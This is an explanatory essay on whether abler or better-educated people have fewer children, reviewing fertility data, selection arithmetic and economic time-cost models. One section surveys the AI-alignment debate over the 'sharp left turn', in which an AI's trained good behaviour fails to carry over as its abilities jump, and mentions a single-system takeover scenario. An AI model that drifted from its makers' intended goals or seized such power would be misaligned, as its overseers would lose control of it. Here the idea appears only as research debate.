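# Intelligence, education and family size: whether abler people have fewer children, and why

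## How ability, schooling and fertility are measured

For more than a century, demographers, economists and biologists have studied whether people who do well on reasoning tests, or who stay longer in education, have larger or smaller families. Most have found smaller ones. Reeve, Heeney and Woodley of Menie (2018), in *A systematic review of the state of literature*, pooled 17 sets of data, twelve of them American, and found an average correlation of −0.11 between test scores and number of children, on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. All but one of the 17 gave a negative correlation. The link was about twice as strong among women (−0.13) as among men (−0.06). Reeve and colleagues take this as a sign that ability is declining from one generation to the next, though the pooled correlations do not depend on that claim. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald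 Fisher, who built much of modern statistics and were all eugenicists, also worried about such a decline.

The pattern is odd because people with higher test scores tend to have higher status and income. In *Cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born 1951–1967*, Kolk and Barclay (2019) explain that an evolutionary biologist would expect high status to bring partners and the means to support offspring, as it seems to have done in pre-industrial societies, and an economist would expect people with more money to be better able to afford children. Some writers on evolution and on the risks of artificial intelligence answer that greater ability takes a creature further from what natural selection favoured. Economists tend to answer that an hour with a child costs a well-paid parent more in lost earnings.

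The pattern does not hold everywhere. Meitern and Hõrak (2025), in *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*, found that women with only primary schooling had the most children throughout the birth years 1925 to 1977, while better-educated men born since the 1950s had more children than less educated men. Swedish men with higher test scores have more children than men with lower scores, and Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2023), in *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability*, report the same for Norway. Researchers use the term gradient for the change in average family size as ability, schooling or income rises. The gradient is negative if people with more ability, schooling or income have fewer children, and both its size and its sign depend on which people are counted and when.

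### Counting children

Completed fertility is the number of children a person has had by the end of the childbearing years. Groups with the same average can have different shares of childless people. Ten people with two children each average 2.0, and so do ten people of whom five have four children and five have none. Careful studies therefore report childlessness separately. About a fifth of the Swedish men whom Kolk and Barclay followed were childless.

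The age at which children are counted can change which group has more of them, because abler people start having children later. Among the Swedish men who became fathers, those in the lowest of nine score bands had their first child at 27.6 on average, and those in the highest at 31. Before the age of 30, the low scorers therefore have many more children, at some ages twice as many as the highest scorers. By 45, the same high scorers have overtaken them.

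Reeve and colleagues found a similar distortion when they sorted their studies by age. The correlation between score and number of children was −0.14 in samples with an average age under 45 and −0.07 in older samples. Among men it was −0.10 in the younger samples and −0.03 in the older ones, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among women it differed little, at −0.14 and −0.12. The samples came from different places and decades, so age may not explain the whole difference. Still, the direction fits the Swedish result, for which Kolk and Barclay followed the same men as they aged.

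Researchers with good registers wait until people are 45 or 50 to count their children. In one Swedish sample that Reeve and colleagues cite, 99.7% of women and 96.5% of men had finished having children by 45. Surveys often count somewhat earlier. For example, *Demographic processes constrain global growth in gender egalitarianism* uses the number of children that women report at ages 40 to 49. Because of the wait, nobody can yet give a final count for people born much after 1980, and existing counts reflect decisions people made ten or twenty years earlier.

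Counting people's children also requires knowing who the parents are. Birth records almost always identify the mother. In Sweden, Kolk and Barclay could link fathers to over 99% of all births. In Estonia a father is recorded only if the mother reports him, so men have fewer recorded children on average than women. Meitern and Hõrak suspect that the missing fathers are mostly poorly educated. If so, the Estonian figures overstate how many more children educated men have than less educated men.

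### Test scores, schooling and genetic scores

A cognitive ability score is a result on a standardised reasoning test, usually taken in youth. Psychologists often rescale it to IQ, which has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The Norwegian and Swedish armies use a coarser scale, the stanine ("standard nine"), which has nine bands, a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. One band is therefore half a standard deviation, or 7.5 IQ points. The middle band covers IQs from about 96 to 104, and the top band starts at about 126.

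The Norwegian test has three timed parts: 54 vocabulary items, 30 arithmetic items and 36 pattern-completion puzzles. Conscripts typically sat it at 18 or 19, when few had children, so fatherhood probably had little effect on the scores. Schooling could have affected them, and Kolk and Barclay state that education and test performance influence each other. The Norwegian army kept the same questions throughout but changed its norms in 1980, which shifted scores by one band. Bratsberg and Rogeberg were therefore able to use eight bands that mean the same thing in every year. The Swedish army reset its norms annually, so a Swedish score ranks a man only against his own cohort and cannot be used to tell whether men in general were getting better at the test.

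About 2% of the Swedish men came to the conscription examination but did not take the ability test, most likely because of disabilities, and they had 1.0 child on average against 1.8 for those who did. Leaving them out makes the Swedish gradient look flatter than it is. Samples of older school pupils probably miss far more such people and have no record of their children. A bigger gap is that conscription covered only men, so evidence on women's test scores and family size has to come mostly from surveys and school samples. The best data on ability are therefore for the sex in which the negative gradient is weakest.

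Registers record the highest level of schooling each person completed, for both sexes. Researchers who want years of schooling convert the level into years, but *The Long-Term Cognitive and Socioeconomic Consequences of Birth Intervals*, which uses Swedish registers, warns that the result may differ from the time a person spent in education. The meaning of a level also changes across birth cohorts. Stopping after primary school was common among Estonians born in 1925 but much less so among those born in 1975, so people in the later cohort who stopped there may have differed from the majority in more than schooling. Unlike a test score from age 18, schooling can also be affected by having children, as when a pregnant student drops out.

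A polygenic score is a weighted count of many genetic variants that predicts part of the variation in a trait. To build one for schooling, geneticists compare the DNA and educational records of very many people and weight each variant by how strongly it is associated with staying in education. A person's score is the sum of the weights for the variants they carry. Scores can be calculated for both women and men, and events in later life do not change them. Hugh-Jones and Edwards (2024), in *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans*, note that noise in the scores biases estimates of selection towards zero, and that a score can also reflect ancestry, the tendency of similar people to marry, and the environments in which carriers of the variants grow up.

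### Fitness and evolved wants

Biological fitness is the extent to which an individual contributes genes to the next generation by surviving and reproducing. Where almost every infant survives, a person's number of children closely approximates their fitness. Researchers usually divide that number by the average for people born in the same year and call the result relative lifetime reproductive success. A woman with three children in a cohort that averaged two has a value of 1.5. This removes the effect of the general fall in births, so researchers can analyse people born in 1930 and in 1970 together.

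Family size does not account for when people have their children. In a growing population, early parents leave more descendants by a given date than late parents with equally large families. *Very low levels of direct additive genetic variance in fitness*, a study of red squirrels, mentions this limitation when defining its own measure. Kolk and Barclay point out that in a shrinking population late parents have the advantage, because their line shrinks fewer times in a century.

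Genetic variants that leave more copies of themselves in later generations become more common. Leaving more copies is the selected objective of this process, though nobody holds it as an aim. Animals and people want other things, such as sex, the care of infants and status among their neighbours. These are proxies, things that went with leaving descendants in the conditions where the desires for them evolved. The connection depended on circumstances, as sex led to births because people had few ways of preventing them.

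Nearly everybody acts on evolved wants rather than aiming to leave as many descendants as possible. A man who acts on these wants might enjoy sex, love his two children, take pride in his work, and stop at two without feeling that he has failed. A man who aimed to maximize his descendants would use contraception only to space births, if at all. He would eagerly donate to a sperm bank that was short of donors, and he would want a higher salary only to support more children.

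A small family is not evidence that the parents have unusual preferences. Two women with the same fondness for children and for their work may still have different numbers of children because one loses four times as much pay by spending an afternoon at home, or because one met her partner at 24 and the other at 36.

### The selection differential

Suppose a population consists of three equal groups with IQs of 85, 100 and 115, who have 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 children each. With 100 people in every group, the figures are these:

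| IQ | People | Children per person | Children in all | Relative success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 100 | 2.1 | 210 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.0 | 200 | 1.00 |
| 115 | 100 | 1.9 | 190 | 0.95 |

The plain mean of the parents is 100. Counting each parent once per child gives a child-weighted mean of (85 × 210 + 100 × 200 + 115 × 190) ÷ 600 = 99.5. The selection differential is the child-weighted mean minus the plain mean, here −0.5. If every child had exactly its parent's score, the next generation would average half a point less than the parents.

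The same number comes out of the last column. Multiply each group's distance from the mean IQ by its distance from the mean relative success, which gives −15 × 0.05, then 0 × 0, then 15 × −0.05, and average the three products: −0.5 again. That average is the covariance of the trait with relative fitness, and the Robertson–Price identity states that it equals the change in the trait owing to selection:

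$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z)$$

where *z* is the trait and *w* is relative fitness. George Price's fuller equation, which *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* sets out, adds a term for any average difference between parents and their offspring.

Multiplying a correlation by the two standard deviations gives a differential. For Reeve and colleagues' correlation of −0.11, the standard deviations are 15 points for IQ and, as a plausible guess, 0.65 for number of children relative to the average (assuming families average two children with a standard deviation of 1.3). The differential is then about −1.1 IQ points. For Norwegian men it is about half a point in the other direction, and Bratsberg and Rogeberg warn against treating even that as an estimate of how scores will change between generations.

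The change expected in the next generation is smaller than the differential, because children resemble their parents only in part. Breeders estimate the change by multiplying the differential by the trait's heritability, the share of its variation that goes with genetic differences. Hugh-Jones and Edwards use a heritability of 0.51 for cognitive performance, taken from twin studies. At roughly that value, the −0.5 in the example becomes −0.25. The differential also has to be averaged over both parents. If the three groups above are all women, and men's scores bear no relation to their number of children, the average is −0.25 before heritability and about −0.13 after it. If fathers differ by half a point in the other direction, the average is zero. Data on male conscripts alone therefore cannot show the direction for a whole population.

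The breeder's rule also assumes that the link between a trait and fitness is genetic, which it may not be. Hajduk, Walling and colleagues (2020), in *The 'algebra of evolution'*, tested the identity on superb fairy-wrens, small Australian birds that lose 40% of their young in the four weeks between leaving the nest and independence. Heavier nestlings survived more often, and both weight and survival varied partly for genetic reasons, but the researchers found no genetic covariance between the two. A good territory, for example, might make a chick both heavier and more likely to survive, in which case selection on weight would not change how common the genes for weight are.

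Measured IQ and years of schooling rose in the late twentieth century, while Hugh-Jones and Edwards estimate that the genetic scores for both were falling slightly among white Americans. They conclude that environmental change has had a much stronger effect than genetic change.

Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, stress that selection depends on the correlation between genes and fertility, whatever its cause. If people with higher polygenic scores have more children, the average score rises in the next generation. For example, if variants that help people pass exams were more common in cities, and small flats kept city families small, those variants would become rarer even though neither ability nor schooling had prevented any births. The differential of −0.5 would likewise be the same whether able people wanted fewer children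 or wanted just as many but found them too costly.

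## The argument that greater ability leads people away from reproduction

One explanation for small families among able people builds on the difference between what natural selection favours and what people want. Call it the divergence argument. It has four steps:

1. Natural selection kept the genetic variants whose carriers left more descendants.
2. People did not evolve a wish for as many descendants as possible. They evolved proxies, such as the desires for sex, status and the company of children, which usually led to descendants at the time.
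3. Ability and foresight help people satisfy these desires, and help them do so without the births that once followed.
4. The ablest people therefore fall furthest short of the number of descendants they could leave.

The conclusion that greater ability leads people away from reproduction can mean two things. Most people who argue for it mean that abler people have fewer children than others, which is the easier claim to check. It can also mean that abler people fall further short of the number of children they could raise. A wealthy surgeon who has three children but could afford to raise ten falls further short than a poor labourer with three. In this sense, the ablest might fall furthest short even in a country where they had the largest families.

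### Versions of the argument

Sociobiologists, who study social behaviour as a product of natural selection, assumed that individuals use favourable conditions to leave more copies of their genes. In *Social versus reproductive success*, Daniel Vining (1986) argued that modern urban societies contradict this, because people with more wealth, success and measured aptitude, which he grouped together as "endowment", had fewer children. He found the opposite only among people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when births were rising, and he noted that sociobiologists mostly cited those cohorts.

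Kanazawa (2005), in *An Empirical Test of a Possible Solution to "The Central Theoretical Problem of Human Sociobiology"*, proposed an explanation based on contraception. In Canadian and American data, wealthier men had more sex and more partners than poorer men, which satisfied their evolved desire for sex, but they did not have more children. Kanazawa explained this with a theory that people evolved specific responses to problems our ancestors met regularly, such as finding a mate or raising an infant, and general intelligence to solve the occasional problem nobody had faced before. Condoms and pills are new in evolutionary terms, so the theory predicts that more intelligent people should use them better, even if they are no better at finding partners.

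He tested the idea on the General Social Survey, a repeated interview survey of American adults. Lower-class respondents had more children than the rest, but the classes did not differ in the family size they considered ideal. That fits his view that poorer people want the same number of children but have more trouble stopping at it. However, the question was about the ideal for "a family", which may differ from what respondents wanted for themselves. In the same analysis, each extra year of schooling was associated with an ideal about 0.03 children smaller, or about 0.13 smaller for four extra years.

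Kanazawa also found that, among people with above-median vocabulary scores, those who had had more sexual partners had fewer children. Below the median, the link was weakly positive and could have been chance. He took this as a sign that intelligent people use contraception better, but even perfect contraception would only remove the link between partners and children, not make it negative. People with many partners may instead have spent fewer years in a settled couple. He expected the pattern to be stronger in men and reported that it was, because the men's result was more statistically significant. But the women's estimate was almost three times as large, though less precise.

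Twenty years later, Yong and Kanazawa (2025), in *Able but unwilling*, put more weight on preferences. In a British and an American national sample, more intelligent people reached puberty earlier but had sex later, had less of it and had fewer children. They conclude that intelligent people could reproduce sooner but tend not to, because intelligence goes with preferences that are new in evolutionary terms. This differs from the claim about contraception. It also fits awkwardly with the idea that ability helps people enjoy the proxies without the births, since intelligent people who have less sex would have to be getting more of some other proxy.

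The economist Bryan Caplan made a shorter argument in *Fruit Flies and Foresight; or, Evolution for Dummies*, a post that Econlib published. He was answering the objection that intelligence is so useful that selection should have removed genetic differences in it. Biologists had bred fruit flies for quick learning, and after 20 generations most of the flies could learn in one session to avoid a juice that contained quinine, which took ordinary flies three to five. But fewer of their larvae survived when they had to compete with ordinary larvae for scarce food. Caplan sees a drawback to human intelligence too. Smart people have more foresight, so they behave more responsibly about sex and have fewer children. He cites a gap of 0.88 children between the most and least intelligent respondents in an American youth survey. (The post prints "more" where his argument needs "fewer", evidently a slip.)

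The main rival to this argument appeared in an online debate about AI. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell (2023) argued that humans are a great success by evolution's own standard, and put their success at more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. One commenter agreed and was not troubled by low birth rates in rich countries, reasoning that groups with bigger families would inherit the world. The commenter also mentioned that women with low IQ and little education have more children, and gave the popular explanation that well-educated women have satisfying careers and so lose more by having a child. Economists have turned this explanation into a formal model of the cost of parents' time.

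Another commenter concluded from the same facts that humans "defect against evolution's goals as soon as they have the opportunity", since the people most able to choose how many children to have were choosing to have fewer. The first commenter expected selection to correct this fairly quickly, as people who love having children replaced those who do not. The second doubted it, arguing that if evolution could easily produce such people, it would have done so long ago. The two agreed about who has fewer children, but birth counts alone could not settle their disagreement about what the pattern means.

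### Why writers on AI risk took an interest

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use human evolution as a warning about AI alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue what its makers intended. Engineers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting it to do better on some objective. Natural selection likewise shaped our ancestors by their success in leaving descendants, yet people invented condoms. Soares expects that an AI system's abilities will at some point increase suddenly, enough to master physics and bioengineering, and that the good behaviour it learned in training will not carry over. He calls this the sharp left turn.

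If abler people's wants differed more from what evolution selected for, even within our species, the warning would be somewhat stronger, just as medical evidence is stronger when a larger dose goes with a larger effect. A commenter who argued at length with Cannell used the human data in this way, describing two possible worlds. In World A, our evolved drives lead to descendants only if our surroundings resemble those of our ancestors and we do not have too much power. In World B, the drives keep working as people become more powerful. The commenter thought we live in World A, and cited as evidence low birth rates in developed countries and the tendency of people to have fewer children as they gain wealth and education.

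In *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue from technology and falling birth rates, not from differences in IQ. They say that people compete for promotions and places at elite universities far more than for chances to donate to sperm banks, and that most tyrants never tried to use their power to have thousands of children. They also imagine a treatment that replaces the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, prevents all illness and leaves the child's personality unchanged. They think plenty of parents would be thrilled, and that most people therefore care about children and families rather than genes. The argument from this treatment would be just as strong if abler people turned out to have more children than others.

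### Whether selection has an objective at all

Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, argues that selection favours particular traits, which change over time, rather than having one constant target. Light-coloured peppered moths did better in England until soot blackened the cities, then dark moths did better until the air cleared. Some bacteria thrive by making a toxin and its antidote, until every surviving rival is immune and making the toxin wastes energy. Biologists can calculate fitness in all these cases, but Sotala argues that it only measures how strongly selection favours whichever trait is winning. He adds that people still pursue most of what selection did favour in them, including sex and the care of children.

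A commenter on *Are humans misaligned with evolution* (2023), a follow-up to Cannell's post, argued that nobody can be misaligned with selection, because it is just what happens when some things make more copies of themselves than others.

Both critics are right that selection has no aim, but the divergence argument doesn't need it to have one. The argument needs only a fixed measure, and the number of children a person has relative to others born in the same year is enough. Their objections do count against describing able people as "defecting", since there is nobody for them to defect from.

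Cannell judges evolutionary success by how well the species does, while his critics judge it by how common a gene becomes relative to its rivals. One critic imagined a gene that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more, while each copy makes everybody in the species reproduce slightly less. The gene would spread to every member, even if the species then died out. Cannell replied that the gene could fail in the long run by being too successful, and that selection on larger groups therefore tends to produce defences against such genes. Another commenter thought the critics' measure was wrong because it would count a gene as a complete success if it cut a population from a million to ten and all the survivors carried it.

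The relative count is the natural choice for comparing families within one country, since it shows which people's genes are becoming more common. On Cannell's measure, it hardly matters who has the children so long as the species flourishes, so it would not count as a failure if abler people had fewer.

### How far people's wants are from having descendants

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks that most people try to have as many descendants as possible. They disagree about how closely the goals people do pursue match that one. Cannell points to the ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin, and to noble families who talked of bloodlines. In the comments on Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Shoshannah Tekofsky says she knows people, mostly women, who make all their major decisions with the number and quality of their children in mind. They may give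 up some of their fertile years to wait for a better partner.

Rob Bensinger doubted that parents who choose quality over quantity are maximizing their number of descendants. Wealthier countries have lower birth rates, so a real maximizer might prefer to raise many poor children with few options, and would not find the idea revolting. Ben Pace suggested that a woman who stored her eggs and used surrogates might have 50 to 100 children, or even tens of thousands. Tekofsky answered that society would condemn her and might shun her children as well. She also suspects that many parents who say they prefer quality to quantity simply do not want more children at the current cost.

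People like those Tekofsky describes are a problem for the divergence argument, because ability also helps people have children. An able man who badly wants four children is better placed than most to find a partner, buy a big enough house and pay for fertility treatment if needed. The argument only works if ability helps people get the other things they want more than it helps them have children.

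A participant in the discussion of *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* makes an argument that could explain why greater ability might lead people away from having children. Some drives fix behaviour almost completely, as with blinking. Others, such as curiosity and the fear of death, leave people to work out what to do, so the same drive can produce new behaviour once people learn new things. People have always feared disease, for example, but only recently did that fear lead anyone to eradicate smallpox. Reasoning should make the most difference to behaviour when a drive leaves people the most choice. If so, abler people may go further into research, careers and other absorbing pursuits that compete with children for their time. This is a plausible guess, but the participant was discussing humanity as a whole and did not compare abler and less able people.

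Sotala's account of family size supports the opposite view. People limited their families long before modern contraception, by means including infanticide and neglect, and Cannell notes that something like condoms existed 5,000 years ago. Sotala cites a book on the anthropology of childhood to say that foragers have small families because children are a burden to them, while farmers have large ones because children are an asset. He infers that people evolved a way of weighing the benefits and burdens of another child, and that they still use it. If so, a lawyer who stops at one child would be making the same kind of decision as a forager, under modern conditions.

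If abler people give up more by having children, they may have small families for that reason rather than because they want children less. The divergence argument therefore needs evidence about people who would give up similar amounts, or direct evidence about what people want.

The argument also needs evidence about ability itself. Vining's "endowment" mixes wealth, success and test results. Class was a poor stand-in for ability in Kanazawa's survey, where its correlation with vocabulary scores was only 0.24, though he reports the same pattern with either measure. Schooling is no better, because a woman who studies until she is 28 has fewer fertile years left afterwards than an equally able woman who left school at 16. Some of the effect of schooling might still count as divergence if ability and the pursuit of status led the first woman to university, but a difference in family size between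 graduates and other people is not enough to show that they did.

### From people to AI systems

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, imagines evolution as a demigod called Ev, who builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to be good at passing on their genes. She gives them sensible drives, such as a liking for sweet food and an aversion to pain, tests them in Africa and returns in 2025. People still have those drives, but they now eat ice cream, take hormonal birth control and use drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Few care about passing on their genes as such. That was also true in Africa, where it did little harm, but Byrnes thinks it matters more now because people have much more power to change their surroundings.

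Byrnes's story is close to the divergence argument, but it is about the power of a civilisation rather than the ability of a person. The difference matters because members of a civilisation share most of its power. A woman with an IQ of 90 can take the same contraceptive pill as a woman with an IQ of 130. The story gives a reason to expect birth rates to fall as technology improves, but not to expect the cleverer of two neighbours to have the smaller family.

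The differences between people are also small next to those that worry writers on AI. Reeve and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.11 between test scores and family size, which accounts for only about 1% of the variation in family size. People at both ends of the scale have human brains and the same basic drives. An AI system that outperformed every physicist and general might differ from us more in the way we differ from chimpanzees, and humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees. But that comparison depends on what one counts. Commenters on *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* discussed the point that bacteria and trees arguably make up more of life than humans do.

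Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, rejects the analogy for another reason. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that the human outcome had causes specific to evolution, one of which he explained in the comments on Soares's post. Selection could change only the genes that build a brain and its reward system, and each person's values then formed during their own life. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not favour rewards that would make people value it. Engineers adjust an AI model's thinking more directly, and the model will probably have a concept of human values during training.

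James Payor replied that the standard method of training is as blind as evolution, since it keeps whichever small change improves the results, regardless of how the change works. He also thinks our ancestors did have some idea of having many descendants and a powerful family. Pope thinks people did not come to value genetic fitness because the concept came too late, and a higher IQ would not change that. Pope's explanation therefore predicts no relationship between IQ and family size.

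A commenter on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* generalized the objection, arguing that evolution and AI development may share many causes, but the same cause can play a different role in each, so the outcome of one is a poor guide to the other.

Cannell finds the human record reassuring only if power ends up spread over many AI systems, as he expects. Each system would be imperfectly aligned in a different way, so he expects their errors to largely cancel out, as he thinks the differences between people do. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution* he compares a takeover by a single system to one medieval person gaining magical power over the world. He puts the chance that the resulting world would still do reasonably well by the standard of genetic fitness at between 50% and 90%, and he regards the remaining risk as high.

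### Four predictions

Abler people might have fewer children because ability leads them towards other things or because their time costs more. A negative gradient alone does not favour either explanation. The divergence argument, if it is to do any work of its own, also predicts the following:

1. The gradient is negative in both sexes. Men and women both evolved proxies, and both can use ability to satisfy them without having children. If abler men have more children than other men, the argument fails for half the population, or something else outweighs the divergence among men.
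2. The gradient becomes more negative as options widen. Better contraception and more interesting careers should give ability more to work with. The people whom Vining singled out, who had their children between 1935 and 1960, are already a difficulty, because they had more such options than their grandparents did and yet the better-endowed among them had more children.
3. The gradient survives when time costs are equal. Among parents who would lose the same pay by looking after a child, those with higher scores should still have smaller families.
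4. Abler people want fewer children. Yong and Kanazawa suggest as much when they write of preferences that are new in evolutionary terms. Kanazawa's earlier theory implies that people of different ability want equally many, and that abler people have fewer because they are better at avoiding births they do not want. Caplan's argument from foresight does not require any difference in wants either. If the earlier theory is right, abler people have moved no further than anyone else from wanting children. They are just better at stopping when they have enough.

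## The argument that abler parents face a higher cost of time

The main rival to the divergence argument is that abler people have small families because of the pay they lose by looking after children. Doepke (2015) explains in *Gary Becker on the Quantity and Quality of Children* that most scholars once thought family size lay outside economics. Birth rates had fallen in industrial countries while incomes rose, and richer families had as many children as poorer ones or fewer. This suggested to many observers that people's desire for children had weakened. The divergence argument also explains small families by what people want.

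### From the price of children to the price of time

Gary Becker (1960), in *An Economic Analysis of Fertility*, tried to explain family size without first assuming that richer people have different tastes. He treated children as a consumption good, which gives parents satisfaction and competes with other goods for their money. Richer families buy slightly more cars than poorer ones, and much better cars, and Becker expected that a higher income would likewise bring a few more children and much more spending on each. He called expensively raised children "higher quality", but did not mean morally better.

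He therefore expected richer couples to have slightly more children, but most data showed that they had fewer. He attributed the difference to knowledge of contraception, which had spread slowly from the upper classes to everyone else. In a survey of white Protestant couples in Indianapolis, the poorest group had 2.3 children per couple and one of the richer groups only 1.5. But among couples who had planned the number and spacing of all their births, the richest had more than twice as many children as the poorest. The poor couples who planned every birth may have been the ones who most wanted a small family. Kanazawa later gave a similar explanation, based on skill at using contraception rather than knowledge of it.

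Becker insisted in 1960 that a child costs rich and poor parents the same, and mentioned only in a footnote that the rich may value their time more. Jacob Mincer drew attention to time in 1963 by showing that wives with higher wages had fewer children. Willis (1974), in *Economic Theory of Fertility Behavior*, built on Mincer's finding and on Becker's later work about how families divide their time. In his theory, parents raise children by combining their own hours with things they buy. The cost of a child is its opportunity cost, the value of whatever the parents give up to have it. Willis assumed that couples plan their whole lives at marriage, with perfect foresight and perfect control over births, so his theory leaves out the contraceptive mistakes that were central to Becker's.

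Becker and Lewis (1974), in *Interaction between Quantity and Quality of Children*, gave another reason why a child might cost a richer parent more. Suppose a couple with two children spends $10,000 a year on each. They become richer, choose better schools and music lessons, and now spend $15,000 on each. A third child would also cost them $15,000 a year, so their decision to spend more per child has made having another more expensive. Becker and Lewis show that richer couples can end up with fewer children for this reason, even if they would want as many as before had the cost of a child stayed the same. The argument depends on extra income raising the amount parents want to spend per child much more than the number of children they want.

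Jones, Schoonbroodt and Tertilt (2010), in *Fertility Theories*, compare the main economic explanations and doubt that spending per child can by itself explain why better-paid parents have fewer children. In the simplest version of their model, better-paid parents spend more on each child but have no fewer children. The model predicts that they have fewer if, for example, every child receives some quality for free, such as public schooling or inborn talent, and parents add to it with money rather than time.

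### A model with one choice

Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui reduce the theory to one person making one choice. The person divides one unit of time between paid work and children. Working all the time would earn the wage *W*. Each child takes a share *b* of the person's time, so someone with *N* children has an income of

$$Y = (1 - bN)W$$

and chooses *N* to make this sum as large as possible:

$$u(Y) + aN$$

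Here *u*(*Y*) is the person's satisfaction from income *Y*, and each further rise in income adds less to it. The term *a* is the satisfaction from each child, or how strongly the person wants children. Ability affects *W* but not *a* or *u*.

One more child adds *a*. It also costs *bW* in lost pay, and each unit of lost pay takes away *u*′(*Y*), the satisfaction from the last unit of income. The person goes on having children until the gain and the loss are equal:

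$$a = bW\,u'(Y)$$

A higher wage changes the loss in two ways. It raises *bW*, the pay that each child costs, which is the substitution effect. It also raises income, so the person misses each lost unit less, which is the income effect. Differentiating the equation separates them:

$$\frac{dN}{dW} = \underbrace{\frac{u'(Y)}{bW^2\,u''(Y)}}_{\text{substitution effect}} + \underbrace{\frac{Y}{bW^2}}_{\text{income effect}}$$

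The substitution effect is negative because *u*″(*Y*), the rate at which extra income loses its value, is negative.

If *u* is the logarithm, then *u*′ = 1/*Y* and *u*″ = −1/*Y*², so the substitution effect becomes −*Y*/(*bW*²) and exactly cancels the income effect. The person has 1/*b* − 1/*a* children at any wage, because a child takes a fixed share of working time, and so of income. With logarithmic satisfaction, losing a tenth of their income reduces a lawyer's satisfaction by the same amount as a cleaner's.

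The cost of time therefore does not produce small families among high earners by itself. Extra income also has to keep its value better than the logarithm implies. Take *u*(*Y*) = 2√*Y*, with *b* = 0.2 and *a*² = 0.1, so that a child takes a fifth of the person's time and adds about 0.32 in satisfaction. The solution is *N* = 1/*b* − *bW*/*a*², or 5 − 2*W* with these numbers. A wage of 1 gives three children and a wage of 1.5 gives two. The same result appears if the person considers one child at a time:

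| Wage | Pay lost per child | Satisfaction lost with the second child | With the third | With the fourth | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 2 |

Both people would gain 0.32 from a third child. The lower earner has one because it costs her 0.28, but the higher earner does not because it would cost her 0.35.

This case also involves both a substitution effect and an income effect. With three children, the higher earner would have an income of 0.6, compared with the lower earner's 0.4. If a tax took away the extra 0.2, she could still just afford the lower earner's family and income, but she would choose only 1⅓ children on average, because each child now costs 0.3 in pay instead of 0.2. If she got the 0.2 back, she would spend it on having another two-thirds of a child. The substitution effect therefore removes 1⅔ children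 and the income effect restores ⅔, which leaves her family one child smaller than the lower earner's.

Economists often write *u*′(*Y*) = *Y*^(−σ), where a larger σ means that extra income loses its value faster. Logarithmic utility has a σ of 1 and square-root utility a σ of ½. The gradient in this model is negative if σ is below 1 and positive if it is above 1. Jones and colleagues find the same threshold in a similar model. They report that American families have been roughly 3% smaller for every 10% of extra income, and matching this in their model requires a σ of about 0.77.

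### Fathers, couples and paid carers

A father who leaves childcare to his wife loses little pay when he has another child. In the square-root case each extra unit of wage removes *b*/*a*² children, so the effect is proportional to the time he gives. A father who gives no time pays 0.2 in money for each child, whatever his wage. If he wants children as much as the people in the table do, he has three at a wage of 1 and 5.5 at a wage of 1.5. The jump is unrealistically large because people in this model spend all extra income on children as long as the price of a child does not change. The direction holds more generally, because a rise in pay that leaves the cost of a child unchanged has only an income effect.

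Husbands and wives share their incomes, so each one's wage matters to the other's choice. Jones and colleagues work out a model with logarithmic satisfaction in which only the wife's time goes into childcare. The number of children is then proportional to

$$1 + \frac{W_m}{W_f}$$

where *W*ₘ is the husband's wage and *W*f the wife's. Start with equal wages. If the husband's doubles, the couple has half as many children again. If the wife's doubles, they have a quarter fewer. If both double, nothing changes.

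This matters for data on men, because well-paid men tend to marry well-paid women. In this model, if wives' wages rise in proportion to their husbands', men of every income have families of the same size. For richer men to have smaller families, either their wives' wages would have to rise by a larger percentage than their own, which Jones and colleagues think unlikely, or σ would again have to be below 1. The theory therefore easily fits a flat or weakly positive gradient among men, but it fits a strong negative one only if fathers give up a good deal of work for their children or marry women whose time is very valuable.

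Parents can also pay someone else to look after their children. If a carer's wage is 1.5 in the square-root case, parents who earn less than that do better to look after their own children, and family size falls from three children at a wage of 1 to two at 1.5. Parents who earn more hire carers, so the price of a child stops rising with their wage and extra pay has only an income effect. Someone who earns 1.8 has three children again. Family size is therefore V-shaped in wages, falling up to the carer's wage and rising above it.

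Jones and colleagues see no such V in American data and ask why family size keeps falling as income rises, even among people who earn more than a nanny costs. They suggest that parents may find it hard to check whether a nanny is working for the child's long-term good, or may enjoy weekends with their children too much to leave them with a nanny. In either case, raising a child would still take some of a rich parent's own time. They note that economists have yet to work these ideas out formally.

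### What the theory predicts

The time-cost argument predicts that where mothers do most of the childcare, abler women will have fewer children than other women, while abler men will have at least as many as other men. The divergence argument instead predicts a negative gradient in both sexes. If the time-cost argument is right, the gradient among women should also be weaker where they can buy care cheaply, or where grandparents or fathers provide it. It should steepen as women's jobs improve, which the divergence argument also predicts.

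Single parents should show a stronger negative gradient than couples. In a blog post, *The natural selection paper, part 2*, Hugh-Jones explains that a single parent loses many hours of wages by having another child, while couples can share the care or let one partner specialise in it. In the square-root case, a parent who spends a fifth of their time on each child has two fewer children for each extra unit of wage, while a parent who spends a tenth has one fewer.

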